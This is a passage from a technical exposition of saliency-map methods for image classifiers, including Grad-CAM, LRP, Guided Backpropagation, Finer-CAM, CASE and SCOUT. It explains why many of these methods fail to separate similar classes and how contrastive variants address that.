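| Grandala | 1.12 | −0.16 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 2.3 |
| Goldfinch | −0.40 | 0.90 | −0.30 | 0.50 | 0.7 |

All three rows mix the same three feature maps, and only the weights change with the class. A position where no feature map is active stays blank for every class. The head looks almost equally important for the grosbeak and the grandala because "blue" is the only feature map active there, and its weights for the two birds are 3.0 and 2.8. The maps for two classes can differ only where an active feature map has different weights for them, as "wing bars" does on the wing. Similar classes often have similar weights, which helps explain why Williamson and colleagues could find a picture whose two most probable classes had nearly the same Grad-CAM map.

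The maps highlight different regions when the classes depend on different parts of a picture. In one of Zhou and colleagues' photographs, the map for "dome" highlighted the round upper part of a building and the map for "palace" highlighted the flat lower part.

CAM cannot be used without modification on the many networks that have several layers between the last feature maps and the logits. Zhou and colleagues had to remove those layers and retrain, which raised the ImageNet error from 31.2% to 33.4% for a VGG network and from 31.9% to 35.0% for GoogLeNet. For the older AlexNet, the error rose from 42.6% to 51.1%, and adding two convolutional layers reduced it to 44.9%.

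### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed the need for retraining by using gradients in place of the missing weights. Their method first runs the picture through the network and computes the gradient of the target's logit with respect to every value in the last convolutional layer's feature maps. Each number in this gradient, ∂zₜ/∂Aₖ(i), is the rate at which the logit would rise if feature map k became slightly more active at position i. The method then averages these numbers over all positions to get one weight per feature map:

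αₖₜ = (1/N) Σᵢ ∂zₜ/∂Aₖ(i)

Next, it adds up the feature maps with these weights. The last step is a ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero:

Grad-CAM map at position i = ReLU( Σₖ αₖₜ Aₖ(i) )

For a VGG-16 network the result is a grid of 14 by 14 numbers, which the software stretches over the photograph.

On a network with the final layers that CAM requires, Grad-CAM gives the same map as CAM, apart from the ReLU and a constant factor of 1/N. Differentiating the logit gives ∂zₜ/∂Aₖ(i) = wₖₜ/N at every position, so the average gradient is also wₖₜ/N. The factor 1/N is the same for every feature map, so scaling the heatmap for display removes it.

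When more layers follow the feature maps, the gradient varies across positions and images. Averaging over positions discards the variation between them, and the heatmap's values no longer have to sum to the logit. The class still enters only through the weights αₖₜ, so choosing another class changes how much each feature map contributes but not the feature maps themselves.

The ReLU helps when the aim is to find objects. Negative values often lie on objects of other classes, and leaving them in raised the localisation error on ImageNet from 59.65% to 74.98%. But the ReLU also removes evidence against a class. In the table above, it would change the grandala's −0.16 on the wing to 0, so the grandala map would not show that the wing counts against that bird.

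Another check by Selvaraju and colleagues shows that a localisation score may be a weak measure of class discrimination. They replaced each gradient with its absolute value, which removes the difference between a feature map that supports the class and one that opposes it. The localisation error fell slightly, to 58.19%. As they point out, most ImageNet pictures contain only one class, so a method can locate the object without telling classes apart.

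Grad-CAM responds to the class when the evidence for each answer is in a different part of the image. Selvaraju and colleagues applied it to a model that answers questions about pictures, and asked the model what colour a fire hydrant was. The map for "red" highlighted the red lower part, and the map for "yellow" highlighted the yellow cap.

However, a map can be well placed even when the model gives the class a very low probability. In another experiment, Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a dog and a cat imperceptibly so that the network gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and "boxer", the dog's breed, about 10⁻²⁰. The Grad-CAM map for "boxer" still covered the dog. They present this as robustness to the attack, and the method is robust for locating dogs. But the boxer map does not help explain why the network predicted "airliner", and readers cannot tell from its shape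 that the network gave "boxer" almost no probability.

### Asking people which class a map shows

Grad-CAM maps are coarse, so Selvaraju and colleagues multiplied them, pixel by pixel, by the maps from an older method called Guided Backpropagation. Guided Backpropagation produces sharp outlines, but they are nearly the same for every class. The combined method, Guided Grad-CAM, gets its fine detail from Guided Backpropagation and nearly all its information about the class from Grad-CAM.

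"Grad-CAM: Visual Explanations from Deep Networks via Gradient-based Localization" tested whether people could tell which class a map of highlighted evidence was for. The test used pictures with exactly two categories of object from PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of labelled photographs of everyday objects. Each of four methods produced maps for 90 image-category pairs, and 43 workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk supplied nine ratings per map by answering "Which of the two object categories is depicted in the image?" Workers gave the right category for 61.23% of the Guided Grad-CAM maps and 44.44% of the Guided Backpropagation maps. They did so for 53.33% of the maps from Deconvolution, a method related to Guided Backpropagation that also draws sharp outlines.

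The workers chose between the two categories present in the photograph, according to a shorter workshop version also titled *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Das and colleagues, 2016), so guessing would be right half the time. Guided Grad-CAM was 11 percentage points better than guessing. This is a more useful measure of its benefit than its 17-point lead over Guided Backpropagation, because Guided Backpropagation was 6 points worse than guessing.

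A method whose maps do not depend on the class should score about 50%, because a worker who sees the same map for both categories has no reason to change the answer, and so is right for one and wrong for the other. Guided Backpropagation's 44.44% is probably this 50% plus chance variation. Each method received 810 ratings, which would give a standard error of 1.8 points if the ratings were independent. But nine people rated each map, and people looking at the same map tend to make the same mistake. If all nine always agreed, there would be only 90 independent results and the standard error would be 5.3 points. Even then, Guided Grad-CAM's result would be more than two standard errors above 50%, while Guided Backpropagation's would be only about one below.

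The study gives moderate evidence that people can use Grad-CAM to tell apart two kinds of object in one picture, though they got nearly four in ten answers wrong when they only had to match a heatmap to one of two objects. The study did not test two classes that compete for the same object, such as two species of blue bird.

To check faithfulness, Selvaraju and colleagues also compared the maps with the effect of covering patches of the picture. Across 2,510 photographs, the rank correlation between a patch's brightness in the map and the change in the class's score was 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM and 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation. (A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the patches were in the same order on both measures.) Both Grad-CAM methods had higher correlations than Guided Backpropagation, but all three correlations are low.

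Grad-CAM's most practical success was finding a bias. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish doctors from nurses on image-search results in which 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The Grad-CAM maps showed that the classifier relied on faces and hairstyles. After they added female doctors and male nurses to the training set, accuracy on a balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%. With only two classes, evidence for "nurse" is largely evidence against "doctor", so a map for one class was close to a contrastive explanation.

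### The pointing game

The pointing game tests maps against marked regions instead of relying on human judges. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) devised it in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* for photographs that contain several kinds of object. The tester names a category present in the picture, the method draws its map for that category, and the tester finds the map's highest point. The point is a hit if it lies on an object of that category or within 15 pixels of one, and otherwise a miss. Accuracy is the share of points that are hits, calculated for each category and then averaged over the categories. Because the tester supplies the label, the classifier's own mistakes do not affect the score. Only the highest point counts, so a method gains nothing by covering the whole object.

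Many photographs make the pointing game too easy. Always pointing at the centre scores 69.5% on VOC 2007, but only 27.7% on COCO, which has more crowded scenes. Zhang and colleagues therefore also report results for a difficult subset, in which the object fills less than a quarter of the picture and at least one other category is present. On the difficult VOC pictures, using GoogLeNet, pointing at the centre scored 42.6%, Deconvolution 49.4%, the plain gradient 61.4% and CAM 61.9%.

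Excitation Backprop, which sends relevance down from the target's logit through positive weights only, scored 60.4%. In one photograph, its map for "elephant" also highlighted a zebra. Subtracting a second map, for "not elephant", left the highlighting mainly on the elephant. This contrastive version, abbreviated c-MWP, scored 72.3%.

Like other tests of localisation, the game does not measure whether the evidence favours the object's class over a similar one. It also tests only categories that are present in the picture, so a method loses no points for highlighting a zebra as evidence for "bird" when the picture contains no bird.

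Selvaraju and colleagues changed the rules to account for classes absent from the picture. They used each method to draw maps for the classifier's five most probable classes for each picture. They rejected a class if the highest value in its map was below a threshold, and counted the rejection as a hit if the class was not in the picture. Under these rules, Grad-CAM scored 70.58% and c-MWP 60.30% on the same GoogLeNet classifier.

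The new rules test something useful, but the score now depends both on pointing and on whether the height of a map's peak indicates that the class is present. Excitation Backprop scales its maps to a fixed total whatever the class's logit, and the contrastive version almost always leaves some positive region. Neither map's peak was designed to signal that an object is missing. Part of Grad-CAM's ten-point lead may therefore come from the rejections, but the totals do not show how much.

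### Why passing back only positive relevance loses the class

Excitation Backprop's difficulty with the zebra is common to a family of methods that includes Deep Taylor Decomposition and a popular form of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). These methods start with the target's logit, called its relevance, and pass it back layer by layer to the pixels. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) explains the difficulty mathematically.

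At each step, a neuron divides its relevance among the neurons that feed into it. Under the rule these methods share, each of those neurons receives a share proportional to its positive contribution, meaning its activity times the connecting weight. Neurons that made a negative contribution receive nothing. The relevance in one layer is therefore a matrix multiplied by the relevance in the layer above, and no entry of the matrix is negative. For a network with n layers, the map is

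map = Z₁ Z₂ ⋯ Zₙ v

where v is a list of numbers that is zero everywhere except at the target class. Only v depends on the class, and the matrices depend on the network and the photograph.

Take a picture with a cat on the left and a dog on the right, and a network with two neurons in each layer. The first neuron in each layer passes 70% of its relevance to the first neuron below and 30% to the second. The second neuron passes 40% to the first and 60% to the second. As a matrix, written row by row, this is

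Z = [0.7 0.4; 0.3 0.6]

An explanation of "cat" starts with all the relevance on the first neuron of the top layer, v = (1, 0), and an explanation of "dog" starts with all of it on the second, v = (0, 1). In the bottom layer, the first neuron represents the cat's side of the picture and the second represents the dog's.

| Layers passed | "Cat" map: cat's side, dog's side | "Dog" map: cat's side, dog's side |
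|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700, 0.300 | 0.400, 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.610, 0.390 | 0.520, 0.480 |
| 3 | 0.583, 0.417 | 0.556, 0.444 |
| 4 | 0.575, 0.425 | 0.567, 0.433 |
| 10 | 0.571, 0.429 | 0.571, 0.429 |

After one layer, the "dog" map still gives more weight to the dog than to the cat. After two, it gives more weight to the cat, because 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.52. Each further layer shrinks the gap between the maps to 30% of its previous size, and after ten layers they agree to five decimal places.

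The class can still scale the values in the map. If the logit is 12 for "cat" and 8 for "dog", the maps approach 12 × (0.571, 0.429) and 8 × (0.571, 0.429). Software normally rescales each heatmap to its own maximum, which makes the two look identical.

The product approaches a rank-1 matrix, which has the form cγᵀ, where c is a column of numbers and γᵀ a row. Multiplying it by any vector v gives c × (γᵀv), and since γᵀv is a single number, the result is always a multiple of c. Sixt and colleagues prove that an infinite product of non-negative matrices converges to this form if the matrices approach a limit with no column of zeros and no two columns at right angles. Geometrically, the columns of the first matrix are arrows that span a cone in the region where every coordinate is positive or zero. Each new matrix replaces these arrows with non-negative mixtures of them, so the new arrows lie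 inside the old cone, which narrows to a single direction.

A matrix with negative entries can keep the arrows for different classes pointing in different directions. For example, the matrix [0.8 −0.6; 0.6 0.8] turns every arrow through the same angle, so the arrows for "cat" and "dog" stay perpendicular however many times it acts on them.

A real network has a limited number of layers, so the convergence may be incomplete. Sixt and colleagues report that dense layers, in which every neuron connects to every neuron in the layer below, meet the conditions of the theorem. Convolutional layers mix only neighbouring positions, so convergence across the whole picture is slower. Because of this difference, some users of LRP keep the signed rule for the dense layers and use a rule that favours positive contributions in the convolutional layers. On a VGG-16 network, changing the class can then brighten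 or darken whole regions of the heatmap, but cannot bring out different details within them.

### Swapping in a random class

Sixt and colleagues tested the prediction on 200 ImageNet photographs. For each photograph and method, they made one map for the correct class and one for a randomly chosen class, then compared the two using the structural similarity index, which equals 1 for identical images. The similarity was very close to 1 for the methods that converge and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the rest. In one example, a positive-only form of LRP gave almost indistinguishable maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on a photograph with both animals.

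They also measured the convergence inside the network. They replaced the relevance at a late layer with two different sets of random numbers and followed each set separately back to the first layer. With nearly all the modified methods, the two results pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 (1 means the same direction). Even in a network of only six layers, the positive-only form of LRP reached a median similarity above 0.999999.

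Plain LRP and DeepLIFT were the exceptions. Plain LRP passes back negative contributions along with positive ones. In networks of linear layers, ReLUs and max-pooling, it equals the gradient multiplied by the input, and the gradient does not converge in this way.

DeepLIFT explains the difference between the logit and its value on a reference picture, such as a blurred copy. It tracks positive and negative relevance separately but lets them affect each other. For example, negative relevance that passes through a negative weight adds to the positive relevance. When Sixt and colleagues removed only this interaction, DeepLIFT converged, which is good evidence that the interaction is what keeps its explanations specific to the class.

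However, using some negative numbers does not always prevent convergence. One common form of LRP counts positive contributions twice and subtracts negative ones once, and it still converged. A form with the factors 5 and 4 converged less on VGG-16, but its maps were noisy. Rules that produce clean maps tend to lose information about the class.

Grad-CAM avoids the problem because it uses the true gradient and propagates it back only as far as the late feature maps. But low similarity in this test shows only that a map changes with the class. A class drawn at random from a thousand is usually nothing like the correct one, so the test gives little information about whether a map separates similar classes, such as a grosbeak and a grandala.

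Sixt and colleagues suggest that few people had noticed the failure because viewers can blame the network for a strange map, and because the standard image datasets mostly have one class of object per picture, so a map that outlines the main object looks right. They think some uses may not suffer much. For instance, signs of Alzheimer's disease in a brain scan may consist of local detail, with no evidence in the scan for a competing answer.

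### Guided Backpropagation redraws the picture

Guided Backpropagation fails in a similar way, but for a different reason. It changes how the gradient passes through each ReLU. The ordinary gradient passes only where the ReLU's input was positive. Deconvolution passes a gradient only where the gradient itself is positive. Guided Backpropagation requires both the input and the gradient to be positive. Because whether a gradient passes now depends on the gradient itself, the calculation is no longer a fixed chain of matrices acting on v, and the rank-1 argument does not apply.

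Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, show what happens instead. They first consider a small network with random weights, which has learned nothing. It has one layer of filters followed by a ReLU and the logits. Let y be a small patch of the picture, wᵢ the i-th filter and Vᵢ the weight that connects this filter at that patch to the target's logit. For this patch, Guided Backpropagation computes

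Σᵢ max(Vᵢ, 0) × wᵢ, summed over the filters for which wᵢ · y is positive

With many filters, the sum is close to the number of filters times the average of max(Vᵢ, 0) times the average of those wᵢ. The average of max(Vᵢ, 0) is positive and the same for every class because the weights of every class come from the same random distribution. The filters for which wᵢ · y is positive all have a component in the direction of the patch y, and their perpendicular components cancel, so their average points along y. The sum therefore reproduces the patch, and all the patches together reproduce the photograph, whatever the target class.

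The ordinary gradient uses Vᵢ instead of max(Vᵢ, 0). The average of Vᵢ is zero, so the patch disappears and only noise remains. In experiments with random networks, Nie and colleagues obtained a recognisable picture of a cat from Guided Backpropagation and noise from the gradient. Small filters help because the averages converge with fewer of them. A random convolutional network with 64 filters gave a clearer picture than a random dense network with 70,000 hidden neurons.

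Training changes which parts of the picture get through. Early filters learn to detect edges, so smooth areas disappear, and later layers remove more of the background, leaving an outline of the main objects. Nie and colleagues argue that this filtering is nearly the same for every class because the neurons in VGG-16's first dense layer all send back nearly the same picture. Their direct evidence is that two of those neurons, picked at random, had very similar weight distributions. Similar distributions do not prove that the weights are in the same places, so the argument for trained networks is weaker than the proof for random ones.

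Nie and colleagues compared each method's maps for two randomly chosen logits on 10,000 ImageNet pictures. The two maps differed much more for the gradient than for Guided Backpropagation or Deconvolution. In another test, an imperceptible change to a photograph of a panda made the network answer "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed greatly, while the other two hardly changed.

But the gradient maps for two classes were also far apart in a network with random weights, where they were only noise, so a large distance between maps does not mean that they are informative.

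Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Saliency Methods for Explaining Adversarial Attacks*, found that Guided Backpropagation maps retain some information about the class. They used photographs with several labelled objects and drew a map for each object's class, without rescaling the values. Nearly the same pixels were non-zero in every map, as the theory predicts, but the difference in average brightness between two maps ranged from zero to 80% of the brighter one. Rescaling each map for display hides this difference. Average brightness alone does not show which pixels favour one class, but Gu and Tresp also subtracted the maps from each other and found that their patterns differed somewhat.

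### A different reading of the same maps

The argument about rank 1 does not cover Guided Backpropagation, and the argument about redrawing the picture does not cover LRP, yet the two methods produce maps that look much alike. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) propose one explanation for both methods in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*.

They observe that all these methods delete some terms from the ordinary gradient calculation, and that the deleted terms would have pulled the result away from the activity of the layer below. They call this a negative filtering rule. The result at each layer is therefore more similar in direction to that layer's activity, and this similarity carries over to the next layer down. The activity at the bottom is the input image itself, so the map comes to resemble the image. They prove that the map approaches the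 image for a random network with one hidden layer, under weaker assumptions than Nie and colleagues needed. In experiments on VGG-16, the map was closer to the image when more layers used the modified rule.

Zheng and colleagues also question whether rank 1 fully explains LRP's behaviour. They read the rank-1 theory as implying that no change to the upper layers should affect the map. Replacing the upper weights with random numbers did leave the maps nearly unchanged, but deleting almost all of those weights, so that a dense layer kept only 0.25% of its inputs, removed much of the map. Their explanation is that random weights preserve the similarity between the map and the layer's activity, whereas deletion destroys it. The result may limit the earlier theorem more than it contradicts it, because Sixt and colleagues excluded matrices with empty or perpendicular columns, and deleting nearly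 every weight pushes a network towards those cases.

They conclude that such a map shows which information from the picture the network used, and does not score the pixels. The maps are therefore useful for seeing what a network filtered out. In a trained network's map of a bird photograph, for example, the leaves and branches vanish while the bird's edges remain. Comparing maps from different depths can show where in the network the filtering happened. When one network mistook a loupe for a tub, the sequence of maps showed colour and background fading while a drain became more prominent.

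Zheng and colleagues fed Guided Backpropagation maps back into a classifier and measured how much its decision changed. The classifier was right more often on images whose map was enough to support the original decision than on images whose map was not.

None of this makes the map specific to the class. The theorem gives the same picture for every logit. Most of the experiments vary the network's weights or the layer, and none tests whether the map changes when a different class is chosen. Even the word "used" needs care, because the photograph also appears in the map for a random network, which has not learned to use anything in it. On this reading, a dog's outline that appears for both "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" could be an accurate record of what passed through the network, but it would give no reason for choosing the husky over the flute.

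## Making a saliency map that separates two similar classes

Grad-CAM draws similar maps for two similar classes because the classifier's weights for those classes are similar. Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Finer-CAM*, compared the weights of different classes by their cosine similarity (1 means the same direction). Most pairs of classes had low similarity, but each class had a few others with weights similar to its own.

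Blue grosbeak and grandala are the main example in that work. On a photograph of a grosbeak, the Grad-CAM maps for the two birds were nearly identical and mostly covered the body, although the birds differ mainly in wing colour. In the three-bird example, the grosbeak weights have a cosine similarity of 0.79 with the grandala weights and −0.30 with the goldfinch weights.

### Subtracting the rival's weights

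Finer-CAM keeps Grad-CAM's procedure but explains a different number. It replaces the target's logit zₜ with zₜ − γzᵣ, where zᵣ is the logit of a similar class and γ sets the strength of the comparison. The gradient of a difference is the difference of the gradients, so the weight of feature map k becomes

αₖ = αₖₜ − γ αₖᵣ

where αₖₜ and αₖᵣ are the ordinary Grad-CAM weights for the target and the rival. The rest of the method is unchanged. Setting γ to 0 gives Grad-CAM, and setting it to 1 gives a map of the logit difference. The method needs no photograph of the rival, because the classifier's weights already describe it.

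γ is 0.6 by default. With the grandala as the rival, the blue body gets 3.0 − 0.6 × 2.8 = 1.32, the wing bars get 1.0 + 0.6 × 1.0 = 1.6, and the branch gets 0.2, so the wing bars now rank first.

The default also averages the new weights over the three classes most similar to the target. This works only if those classes are similar. Averaging over the grandala and the goldfinch gives 2.46 for the blue body and 0.94 for the wing bars, so the body again gets the larger value. Even among similar classes, averaging can merge several different distinguishing features. For one photograph of a bird with a yellow neck and chest, ordinary Grad-CAM highlighted the yellow areas, which the similar species shared. Separate comparisons with the three most similar species highlighted the wing, the head and the back, respectively.

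*DiffGradCAM* (Piland, Sweet and Czajka, 2025) subtracts the rivals in full and offers three ways to combine them: the mean of their logits, the largest logit, and the logarithm of the sum of their exponentials. The gradient of that logarithm weights each rival by its share of the remaining probability, so the third version is Grad-CAM applied to the weighted contrast. On four networks trained on ImageNet, subtracting the mean changed the Grad-CAM maps by less than 0.001 (the average squared difference between maps scaled from 0 to 1), while subtracting the largest logit changed them by 0.03 to 0.09. Piland and colleagues recommend the mean partly because it reproduces Grad-CAM so closely. This is a reason to avoid it when separating similar classes, because a map that matches Grad-CAM has the same overlap between grosbeak and grandala.

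### Why subtracting two finished heatmaps gives a different result

Subtracting one class's finished heatmap from the other's can mislead, because Grad-CAM's ReLU has already removed the negative values and the software has usually scaled each map to its own maximum. The table shows the effect on the four positions of the bird photograph, with full subtraction.

| Grosbeak minus grandala | Head | Wing | Belly | Branch |
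|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracting the weights first | 0.08 | 2.06 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Subtracting after the ReLU | 0.08 | 1.90 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Subtracting after the ReLU and rescaling | −0.37 | 1.00 | −0.28 | −0.18 |

The ReLU discards the 0.16 by which the wing counted against the grandala. Rescaling does more damage. The head is the brightest part of the grandala's map, but in the grosbeak's map it is a third dimmer than the brightest part. Subtracting the maps therefore makes the head look like evidence for the grandala, even though it slightly favours the grosbeak. Zhang, Gu and colleagues found that subtracting finished maps gave noisy pictures, while subtracting the weights left the background clean.

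For classifiers with two classes, *Divisive Decisions* (2025) subtracts the wrong class's raw class activation map from the correct class's before scaling the result to run from 0 to 1. This is the safer order, but the scaling sets the lowest value to 0, so if any position counts against the correct class, positions that favour neither class appear as mild evidence for the correct one. A colour scale with a fixed neutral point avoids this.

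### A partial subtraction keeps part of the shared evidence

Rearranging the number that Finer-CAM explains shows what the default setting does:

zₜ − 0.6 zᵣ = 0.4 zₜ + 0.6 (zₜ − zᵣ)

Before the ReLU, the map is therefore 0.4 times an ordinary Grad-CAM map plus 0.6 times a map of the logit difference. Anything that raises both logits equally cancels out of the logit-difference map but remains in the Grad-CAM map.

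The earlier test of adding five times the branch's value to every logit makes this visible. The addition changes no probability, but it raises the branch's weight to 5.5 for every bird. Finer-CAM at 0.6 then gives the branch 5.5 − 0.6 × 5.5 = 2.2, which puts it ahead of the wing bars at 1.6 and the blue body at 1.32. With γ at 1, the branch stays at 0. (This is a calculation on the invented classifier, and none of the papers reports such a case.)

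Ordinary classifiers may contain little of this shared quantity. Subtracting the average rival hardly changed the maps of the four ImageNet networks, which suggests that their logits shared no large component. Still, full subtraction protects against it completely and takes no longer to compute. Zhang, Gu and colleagues chose γ = 0.6 after testing values from 0 to 1. Their main score rose quickly with γ, peaked at 0.8 and then fell slightly. Low values outline the whole bird and high values pick out details, so the choice also depends on how much of the bird the viewer needs to see.

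### How much Finer-CAM improves the maps

The main score in the Finer-CAM experiments is the relative confidence drop. It is the fall in the target class's probability when the brightest 5% of pixels in the saliency map are masked, minus the fall in the most similar class's probability. A high score means that the masked pixels mattered more to the target class than to the similar one.

| | Grad-CAM | Finer-CAM |
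|---|---|---|
| Relative drop, Birds-525 | 0.174 | 0.192 |
| Relative drop, CUB-200 | 0.101 | 0.112 |
| Relative drop, Cars | 0.055 | 0.060 |
| Localisation, CUB-200 | 0.582 | 0.629 |
| Localisation, Cars | 0.561 | 0.565 |

The drops improve by about a tenth, or between half a percentage point and two points, which is a small gain. Layer-CAM, a variant of Grad-CAM that makes no comparison between classes, scores 0.186 on Birds-525, which is two thirds of the way to Finer-CAM's result. But the gains are very consistent. Across five datasets, two networks and three underlying methods, adding the comparison raised the 5% score in 29 of 30 cases. The exception was Score-CAM on Birds-525, where the score fell from 0.042 to 0.036.

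Part of the improvement arises because the score compares the target with its most similar class. Using only the second most probable class as the rival gave 0.198 on Birds-525, the third gave 0.178, and the fourth gave 0.174, the same as no comparison. Zhang, Gu and colleagues acknowledge that using the second most probable class optimises the score directly. The methods performed almost the same on the older deletion test, which tracks only the target's probability as pixels are removed.

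The localisation score is the share of a map's brightness that falls inside a box around the object. The rise on CUB-200 means less of the map lies on the background, which happens when similar species share a habitat and the subtraction cancels that shared background. Layer-CAM alone scores 0.625. Because the box surrounds the whole bird, highlighting the wing instead of the body does not raise the score.

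Finer-CAM also works poorly in some of the cases where a contrast would be most useful. In the published failures, Grad-CAM highlighted large areas away from the object, often because the classifier had made a mistake, and Finer-CAM did no better. The classifier used for the main CUB-200 results misclassified 42% of the test photographs. The comparison also adds little when no other class closely resembles the target.

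### CASE chooses the strength of the subtraction automatically

CASE, the method of Williamson and colleagues, uses as rivals the three classes that the model most often confuses with the target. It computes the gradient of each class's logit with respect to the last convolutional layer. Write gₜ for the target's gradient and ḡ for the average of the three rivals' gradients. CASE removes from gₜ everything that lies along ḡ:

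g⊥ = gₜ − (gₜ · ḡ / |ḡ|²) ḡ

The dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the results, and |ḡ|² is ḡ · ḡ. The remainder, g⊥, is perpendicular to ḡ. CASE multiplies g⊥ by the activity of the feature maps, sums over the maps and applies a ReLU.

With the grandala as the only rival, gₜ · ḡ is 3.0 × 2.8 − 1.0 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 7.65, and |ḡ|² is 9.09. Their ratio is 0.84, so CASE subtracts 0.84 times the grandala's weights. This is equivalent to Finer-CAM with a γ that depends on the two classes.

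| | Blue body | Wing bars | Branch | Branch after the addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| Finer-CAM, γ = 0.6 | 1.32 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| CASE | 0.64 | 1.84 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Full subtraction | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |

The automatic strength works well with the added branch. A large shared quantity makes the two gradients more similar, which raises the ratio to 0.96 and removes most of the branch.

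The same rule also gives poor results in two other situations. One arises when the gradients point in roughly opposite directions, which makes the ratio negative, so CASE adds the rival's weights instead of subtracting them. The ratio for the goldfinch is −0.58. The weight on the blue body falls from 3.0 to 2.42, although the blue body is the main reason for preferring grosbeak to goldfinch, and the weight on the irrelevant branch rises from 0.5 to 0.79. Opposed gradients are less likely between classes that a model often confuses, but the rule does not exclude such cases.

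The other problem arises when the two gradients point in the same direction. Suppose a class had twice the grandala's weight for every feature. Its logit would be 4.6 against the grandala's 2.3, and full subtraction would show where the lead came from. CASE would leave a blank map, because it discards evidence that differs between the classes only in amount.

Williamson and colleagues checked for blank maps by dividing the length of g⊥ by the length of gₜ. None of the 4,774 maps had a ratio below either one in a million or one in ten thousand. Both limits are lenient. The ratio is the sine of the angle between gₜ and ḡ, so it falls below one in ten thousand only if their cosine similarity exceeds 0.99999999. A map built from 1% of the original gradient would pass, and after rescaling for display it would look as strong as any other. Printing the ratio beside each heatmap would show viewers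 when little of the gradient remains. For the grosbeak against the grandala, the ratio is 0.61.

CASE was more sensitive to the choice of class than the standard methods in its own tests. Those tests did not include Finer-CAM, so the choice between CASE and Finer-CAM has to be based on their formulas.

### Contrast in methods that pass back relevance

Excitation Backprop and positive-only LRP need a different kind of correction, because their maps for any two classes converge as relevance passes down through the layers. For Excitation Backprop, Zhang and colleagues add an imaginary output neuron for "not elephant", whose weights are the elephant neuron's with the signs reversed. Relevance for "elephant" goes to the neurons below that support the class, and relevance for "not elephant" goes to those that oppose it. The method scales each set of relevance values to a total of 1, subtracts the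 second from the first, and passes the difference down through the remaining layers by the usual positive-only rule.

The subtraction has to happen near the top of the network. On the difficult VOC images, scaling two complete maps and then subtracting one from the other reduced the pointing-game score from 72.3% to 58.1%. Subtraction does nothing for class activation mapping, because reversing the sign of the weights only reverses the sign of the map, so subtracting the reversed map from the original doubles every value.

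"Not elephant" is also a poor substitute for a specific alternative class. In the three-bird example, the grosbeak has no negative weights, so "not grosbeak" receives no relevance. The subtraction, which doesn't use the grandala's weights, leaves the map unchanged, with two thirds of the relevance on the blue body.

Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, applied the idea to LRP. They make a map for the target and a map for its opposite, subtract, and keep the positive values:

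map = max(0, R − R_opposite)

Contrastive LRP builds the opposite of the target class either by reversing the last layer's weights, as above, or by dividing the target's score equally among all the other classes. The maps for the target and its opposite start with the same total relevance, so they need no rescaling before the subtraction. On photographs with zebras and elephants, plain LRP highlighted both animals for either class, while both contrastive versions highlighted only the animal that matched the target class.

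Gu and colleagues also covered a small patch at the brightest point of each map and measured the fall in the class's output. On AlexNet, the average fall was 0.162 with LRP and 0.209 and 0.203 with the contrastive versions. On VGG-16, it was 0.371 with LRP, 0.384 and 0.391 with the contrastive versions, and 0.448 with Guided Backpropagation. Guided Backpropagation draws nearly the same map for every class, so a high score on this test is little evidence that a method separates classes. Gu and colleagues also acknowledge that their maps for similar classes remain similar. With a thousand classes, an opposite made from all the others consists mostly of classes that look nothing like the target, so subtracting it leaves whatever the target shares with the few classes that resemble it.

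Sixt and colleagues object that neither correction removes the convergence, because the signal still passes through the same non-negative matrices after the subtraction. In the earlier two-neuron example, the difference between the "cat" and "dog" maps after ten layers is 0.000006 on the cat's side and −0.000006 on the dog's. If this difference were scaled to full brightness, it would look like a perfect map of the cat. Subtraction can therefore recover real information from two maps that look identical. But the class now affects only a tiny part of the calculation, and with more neurons per layer, repeated mixing would usually push the differences for other pairs of classes towards the same pattern too.

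Sixt and colleagues predict that contrastive Excitation Backprop would become less sensitive to the class in networks with more dense layers. The pointing game gives some evidence against this at moderate depth. VGG-16 has three dense layers and GoogLeNet has one, yet the contrast raised the score on difficult pictures by about 12 points for both. However, those maps stopped at an intermediate layer, before the relevance had passed through the whole network. The corrections are therefore reasonable for separating dissimilar classes, such as a zebra and an elephant, but there is no good evidence that they can separate similar ones, such as a grosbeak and a grandala.

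### SCOUT multiplies three maps

Multiplication is an alternative to subtraction. Wang and Vasconcelos (2020), in *SCOUT*, look for regions that support the target, do not support the rival, and make the classifier confident. Write a(p) for an attribution map of the output p, computed by multiplying gradients by activations. The SCOUT map at each position is

a(pₜ) × [max a(pᵣ) − a(pᵣ)] × a(s)

where pₜ and pᵣ are the probabilities of the target and the rival, s is a confidence score, and the maximum is over all positions. A region needs a high value in all three factors to stand out.

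The paper tests three confidence scores: the largest class probability, a measure of how concentrated the probabilities are on a few classes, and a score from a second network trained to predict which pictures are hard. The score from the second network worked best. With the largest class probability, the third factor adds no information when the target is the predicted class and all the maps come from the same layer. The largest probability is then the target's own, so the product is just the square of the first map, which looks sharper.

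The middle factor can also erase a real difference, because it is always zero at the rival's brightest position. If the target's evidence there were 5 and the rival's were 2, subtraction would give the target a lead of 3, but SCOUT would give zero.

SCOUT explains both sides of the comparison, whereas a subtraction on a single photograph explains only one. It makes a second map on a photograph of the rival class, with the two classes exchanged. For a Laysan albatross and a sooty albatross, the maps highlighted the throat and bill in both photographs, so the viewer could compare the Laysan's white throat and yellow bill with the sooty's black ones.

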